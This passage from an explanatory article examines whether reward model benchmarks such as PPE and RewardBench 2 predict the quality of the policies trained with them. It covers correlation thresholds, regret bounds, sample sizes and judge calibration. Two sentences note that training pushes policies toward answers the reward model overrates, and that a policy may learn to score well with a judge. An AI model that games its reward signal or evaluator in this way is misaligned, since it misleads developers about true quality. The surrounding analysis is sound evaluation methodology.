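In an invented example, four of nine reward models lead to good policies and five to bad ones. A benchmark gives the same high score to all four good reward models and one bad one, and the same low score to the other four. The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is exactly 0.80. If the bad reward model scores slightly higher than the four good ones, a developer who picks the top scorer gets a bad policy. With 113 reward models, 56 of them good, the correlation is still 0.98 when one bad reward model is scored as high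 as the good ones.

A sharper version of the argument, which covers choices made separately for several tasks, gives Viola's main rule. A correlation guarantees nothing unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

At a correlation of 0.90, the guarantee no longer holds once there are 15 candidates. For the 113 reward models in the RewardBench 2 study, it would require a correlation above 0.987, but the correlation was 0.87. For PPE's nine reward models, Viola's exact formula gives a threshold of about 0.838, which is higher than both of its correlations, 0.77 and 0.80. Neither team claimed this guarantee.

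The published results also show what the top scorer actually cost in each experiment:

| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | Lost by taking the top scorer | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, accuracy on human votes, DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0 | 44 Arena points |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 17 | 0.91 | 0 | 35.6 points |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 6.2 points | 22.7 points |
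| RewardBench 2, PPO, decent matched models | 9 | −0.26 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

The first and third correlations are almost identical, but choosing the top-scoring reward model lost no policy performance in one experiment and more than a quarter of the full range in the other. In the last row, the correlation has the wrong sign, but the loss is under a point because all nine reward models worked.

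Viola also considers screening, in which the evaluator only draws up a shortlist and someone tests every candidate on it. In the PPO experiment with 17 reward models, training a policy with each of the three top scorers and keeping the best would still have lost 4.3 points, because all three reward models had the wrong lineage. A shortlist of five would have reduced the loss to 0.3 points.

A developer may also have fewer candidates than the study did, for example because of licences or model size. This can make an evaluator look much worse. Using one robot simulator to choose among all six control programs lost only 1.7 points per task, but the loss was 14.2 points when the choice for each task was limited to the two programs the simulator confused most badly.

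### Measures closer to the decision

Correlation gives weak guarantees partly because it works with squared errors, which give small mistakes little weight. Viola prefers a measure from robotics called the mean maximum rank violation. For each candidate on each task, one finds the largest real gap between it and any other candidate that the evaluator has ranked on the wrong side of it. The measure is the average of these gaps, so 0 is perfect. The regret is at most $K$ times this average, or half that if the evaluator always ranks a single candidate first.

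With pairwise accuracy, the guaranteed limit on loss also falls in proportion to the number of mistakes, but every wrong pair counts equally, however far apart its two members are. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points among five candidates, an evaluator would need a rank violation of at most 0.02 with a single favourite on each task, a pairwise accuracy of at least 99.5%, or a correlation of about 0.9995.

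These guarantees apply to the choice on each task, but not to the choice of one candidate for all tasks. An evaluator can order the candidates correctly on every task and still give the highest average score to the worst of them, if its scores exaggerate the differences on the one task where that candidate does well. A reward model benchmark that averages several domains could go wrong in the same way.

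Viola tested the measures on PPE's stored answers, using five sets of about 500 questions and 14 reward models, one of them a simple rule based on length. The candidates are the 32 answers to a question, and the evaluator is the reward model that picks one. Every question kept in PPE has at least one right answer, so the regret is how often the reward model picks a wrong one.

No correlation came close to the threshold for guaranteeing anything, which is 0.954 for 32 candidates. The highest, calculated over all questions and answers together, was 0.473. It falls short partly because reward scores for different questions aren't comparable. Adding a constant to every score for one question changes the correlation but not the answer that best-of-32 returns.

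Viola then tested which measure best ranked the reward models by their actual regret. An agreement of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The figures are medians over the five sets.

| Measure | Agreement with actual regret |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.86 |
| Average correlation within each question | 0.82 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.66 |
| Correlation over all answers | 0.64 |

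Pairwise accuracy, which the benchmarks already report, agreed best with regret. However, Viola calculated both from the same answers, so accuracy on a benchmark with different questions would probably agree less well. The audit also covers only best-of-N. In 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and question set, the reward model did worse than always returning the same numbered sample, such as the seventh, though Viola chose the best number with hindsight.

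### The worst case and the likely case

One objection is that these guarantees describe worst cases rather than probabilities, as Viola says. The worst case covers every possible pattern of errors, including many that no real benchmark would produce.

The worst loss consistent with a published correlation can be much larger than the actual loss. In an audit of low-compute methods for ranking 15,625 neural network designs, the correlations could not rule out a loss of 67 points, but the best method lost 2 points and the median method 5.4. In simulations with random errors, the worst regret consistent with the correlation was 31 times the average regret when the errors were fairly large and 180 times when they were small.

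The reward model errors that matter in policy-gradient training aren't random, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. A developer can therefore assume neither that the errors are independent nor that they are the worst case.

A more typical figure needs a model of the errors. If benchmark scores and downstream results follow a joint normal distribution, the probability that the higher-scoring of two reward models gives the better result is

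$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $g$ is the gap between their benchmark scores, measured in standard deviations of all the scores.

| Correlation | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 53% | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.77 | 58% | 67% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.87 | 62% | 73% | 89% | 99% |

Even when the correlation is 0.87, a reward model with a small lead on the benchmark is only slightly more likely than not to produce the better policy. At 0.40, the upper limit that Shang and colleagues found for accuracy in policy-gradient training, a reward model that leads by two standard deviations is still the wrong choice about a quarter of the time.

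### One choice in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, as Frick and colleagues did, and has two new reward models, X and Y. X agrees with 63% of PPE's human votes and Y with 60%. How much better will the policy trained with X be?

A line fitted to the nine published results rises by 4.1 Arena points for each percentage point of accuracy, so the best guess is a lead of 12 points. That would win X's policy just under 52% of votes against Y's. But the nine policies typically miss the line by 13 points, and the slope itself has a standard error of 1.55. The standard error of the predicted lead is

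$$\sqrt{2 \times 13.2^2 + (3 \times 1.55)^2} \approx 19$$

The first term is the scatter of two separate policies, and the second is the uncertainty in the slope over a gap of 3 percentage points. With only nine results, the 95% prediction interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side, from Y leading by 33 points to X leading by 58.

X has about a 73% probability of being the better choice. For that probability to reach 90%, the gap in accuracy would have to be nearly 8 percentage points. The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest gap at which the whole 95% interval would favour X, is more than 24 points. The accuracies of the nine reward models span only 10 points, so no realistic difference would reach that threshold.

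The expected loss from trusting the benchmark is modest, at about 4 Arena points compared with training both policies and keeping the better one. This average includes the cases where X turns out better. A developer can weigh the loss against the price of a second run and enough votes to tell the policies apart. The calculation assumes that X and Y resemble the nine reward models in the experiment, and it does not cover PPO.

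### Designing a better study

A validation study should begin by stating which training runs it covers, for example "policies of about 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on conversation prompts up to a KL divergence of 20, using classic reward models from the same model family". Results from one class of runs may not apply to another, as the mismatched PPO runs showed. Researchers should also fix the length of the runs in advance and report quality at several levels of KL divergence, not only at the best checkpoint.

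The reward models should span the range that developers would consider. Researchers can include a few very poor ones to find the point below which training fails, but they should also report the correlation without them.

Nine reward models are too few. It would take about 27 to keep the interval around an observed correlation of 0.80 above 0.60, and about 50 to keep it above two thirds. Viola reaches a similar number by a different method. At least 19 tested candidates are needed to make a 95% guarantee about a new candidate that is sure to be informative and assumes nothing about the errors. This too is a worst case. In an audit of translation metrics with at most 20 systems, guarantees calculated without one system held in about 99% of cases when that system was added back.

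Correcting a correlation for noise requires knowing how much results vary between training runs with the same reward model, which can only be measured by repeating runs. Repeating them need not make the estimate much less precise, even if the total number of runs is fixed. Suppose that a team can do 60 runs, that the true correlation is 0.80, and that variation between runs is as large as the real differences between reward models. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.12 with 60 reward models and one run each, and about 0.13 with 20 reward models and three runs each.

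Telling two particular reward models apart takes far more runs. If the standard deviation is roughly 0.6 points, as in the PPO experiment, a study would need about 20 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

The published result should include a prediction interval for a new reward model, because developers need one. Viola proposes a "validation card" that goes beyond the medical reporting checklists by asking for the complete tables of scores and outcomes, the number of trials behind each outcome, and the regret of each decision. Both reward model teams published enough results for the calculations above. In the audits, Viola set the hypotheses and the thresholds for judging them before reading any evaluator's scores, although no outside body recorded the date. Of the 20 predictions that didn't follow almost automatically from the theory,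 six failed, and the paper lists them.

### Cheaper outcomes from a few true labels

A study with 60 policies would need a large number of human judgements. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan show how to reduce that number with a language model judge. The judge scores every answer, and a more trusted source labels a small share of them. The method uses these labels to convert the judge's scores into estimates of true quality.

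The conversion uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Suppose answers scored 6, 7 and 8 by the judge have average true ratings of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58, with the same number of labels at each score. Since a higher score shouldn't mean lower quality, the method averages the last two ratings and assigns 0.60 to both scores. A new policy with half its answers at 6 and half at 8 would then get an estimated quality of 0.55. An optional step accounts for biases such as a preference for long answers.

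Landesberg and Narayan tested this on five policies, treating GPT-5's verdicts as the truth and assuming that each verdict cost as much as 16 judge scores. With 5% of answers labelled, the method put 99% of policy pairs in the right order at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. That saving is consistent with GPT-5 labelling only the base policy's answers. If judge scores for one policy's answers cost 1 unit, scoring all five policies costs 5 units and labelling 5% of one policy's answers adds 0.8, for a total of 5.8 units, compared with 80 for labelling everything. Checking each new policy with a few labels of its own would cost more.

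In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value, whereas the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. With 5% of answers labelled, about 90% of the remaining uncertainty came from the conversion, so labelling more answers would reduce it much more than collecting more judge scores.

They also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting the base policy's existing ones according to how likely each new policy was to write them. This ordered 38% of policy pairs correctly, and 47% after they stabilised the weights, which is no better than guessing. The base policy had rarely written the kinds of answers that the new policies favoured.

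Ranking these five policies may have been easier than ranking policies that differ by a point or less, since one of the five was deliberately unhelpful. A study of human preferences would also need labels from people instead of GPT-5, including some for every trained policy, because training may have taught a policy to score well with the judge. The method lowers the cost of evaluating each policy but not the cost of training it.

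### Testing the prediction on new reward models

The researchers can then test their fitted line on reward models that were not used to fit it, preferably later ones from other developers. They would publish a 95% prediction interval for each policy's result, train the policies, and count how many results fall outside their intervals. If the intervals are right, the chance of two or more misses in ten is only about 9%.

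A laboratory that adopts the benchmark can apply the same test to the training runs it randomly selects for auditing. If the line's predictions miss for several of these runs, that would be a reason to refit it.
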